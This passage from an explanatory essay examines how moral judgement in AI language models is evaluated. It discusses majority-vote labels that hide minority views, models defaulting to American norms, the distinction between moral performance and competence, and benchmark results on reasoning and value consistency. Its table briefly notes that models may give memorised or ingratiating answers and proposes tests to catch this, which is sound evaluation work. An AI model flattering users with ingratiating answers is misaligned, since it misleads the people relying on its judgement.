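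Asking everyone does not protect a small minority. Suppose 10% of a population belongs to a group that considers some practice wrong, and everyone else considers it acceptable. Researchers ask three randomly chosen people and record the answer most of them give. At least two of the three will belong to the minority only 2.8% of the time. A model that ignored the minority would therefore match the recorded answers 97.2% of the time, and its high score would not reveal the problem. Larger panels make the problem worse. With eleven people, the minority's answer would prevail in only 0.03% of cases.

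Averaging ratings has a similar effect. In the comparison by Strimling and colleagues, a participant whose community sees a behaviour differently counts as less accurate. An average may also match nobody's view, as happened on a smaller scale with the group averages in the cooking game. If half of a care home's residents rate a practice 0 out of 9 and the other half rate it 9, the average of 4.5 makes the residents look indifferent when they are sharply divided.

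When a user does not name a society, models tend to use an American standard. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to rate the scenarios without naming a society. Three gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. The answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so a user elsewhere might be getting an inaccurate version of American norms.

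A designer could keep each group's judgements separate and have the system report disagreement. This would make minority views visible, but the designer would still have to choose the groups and decide what the system should do when they disagree. If one group wants to exclude its neighbours, for example, the two groups' views on that question do not obviously deserve equal weight.

### Do right answers show moral understanding?

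A system could give good answers for poor reasons, such as by repeating what it had read about similar cases. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in Large Language Models* (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Competence is important if a model is to help allocate organs for transplant, because it gives people reason to expect good answers in untested cases.

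UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, describes the problems the paper identifies and the tests it proposes.

| Problem | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Models have read the standard moral problems and the commentary on them | Write new cases designed to defeat memorised or ingratiating answers |
| Small changes in wording or format can reverse a model's answer | Repeat each case with different wording and in different formats |
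| Whether an act is wrong depends on several features of the context | Vary relevant and irrelevant features separately |
| Moral standards differ between cultures and fields of work | Develop evaluations specific to each culture, perhaps through a global initiative |

Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference. A competent model's verdicts would reflect this. Delphi's different verdicts on killing a bear are the right kind of evidence, but a few successes cannot show that a model responds reliably to morally relevant details.

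Researchers have run some tests of this kind. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had models and people analyse 12 cases. Judges who did not know who had written each analysis rated the models' at least as highly as the people's. The models did worse, relative to people, when the researchers added irrelevant details. Lazar reports that in a later test with 1,000 cases, such details no longer stopped models from identifying the morally relevant features.

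Lazar also reconsiders *MoReBench*, a benchmark that scores a model's moral reasoning against criteria written by philosophers. The best models scored between 60% and 70%, but nobody had measured how well people would do. When Lazar and a colleague gave models the same instructions as the philosophers and had the models write the criteria, scores rose as high as 89%. Lazar concludes that reasoning about single written cases is solved or soon could be.

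Models do less well at holding consistent values across cases. Lazar's team wrote series of seven statements in which one desirable feature steadily increased, then had models choose between each statement and an unrelated alternative. A model with consistent values should choose the statement more often as the feature increases. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for consistency, compared with 10% for a model not trained to act as an assistant. A model with inconsistent values is hard to predict in situations unlike those it was trained on.

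May does not think current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Lazar thinks current systems are closer to some aspects of competence than most people believe. The two may disagree less than it seems, because Lazar's most favourable results concern analysing written cases, which he distinguishes from being disposed to act well.

The objection to learning from common judgements applies even to an ideal test of competence, because whoever writes it has to decide which features of a case are morally relevant. It is easy to decide that the day of the week is irrelevant, but a slaveholder writing the test in 1850 would have listed race as relevant and marked down any model that ignored it.
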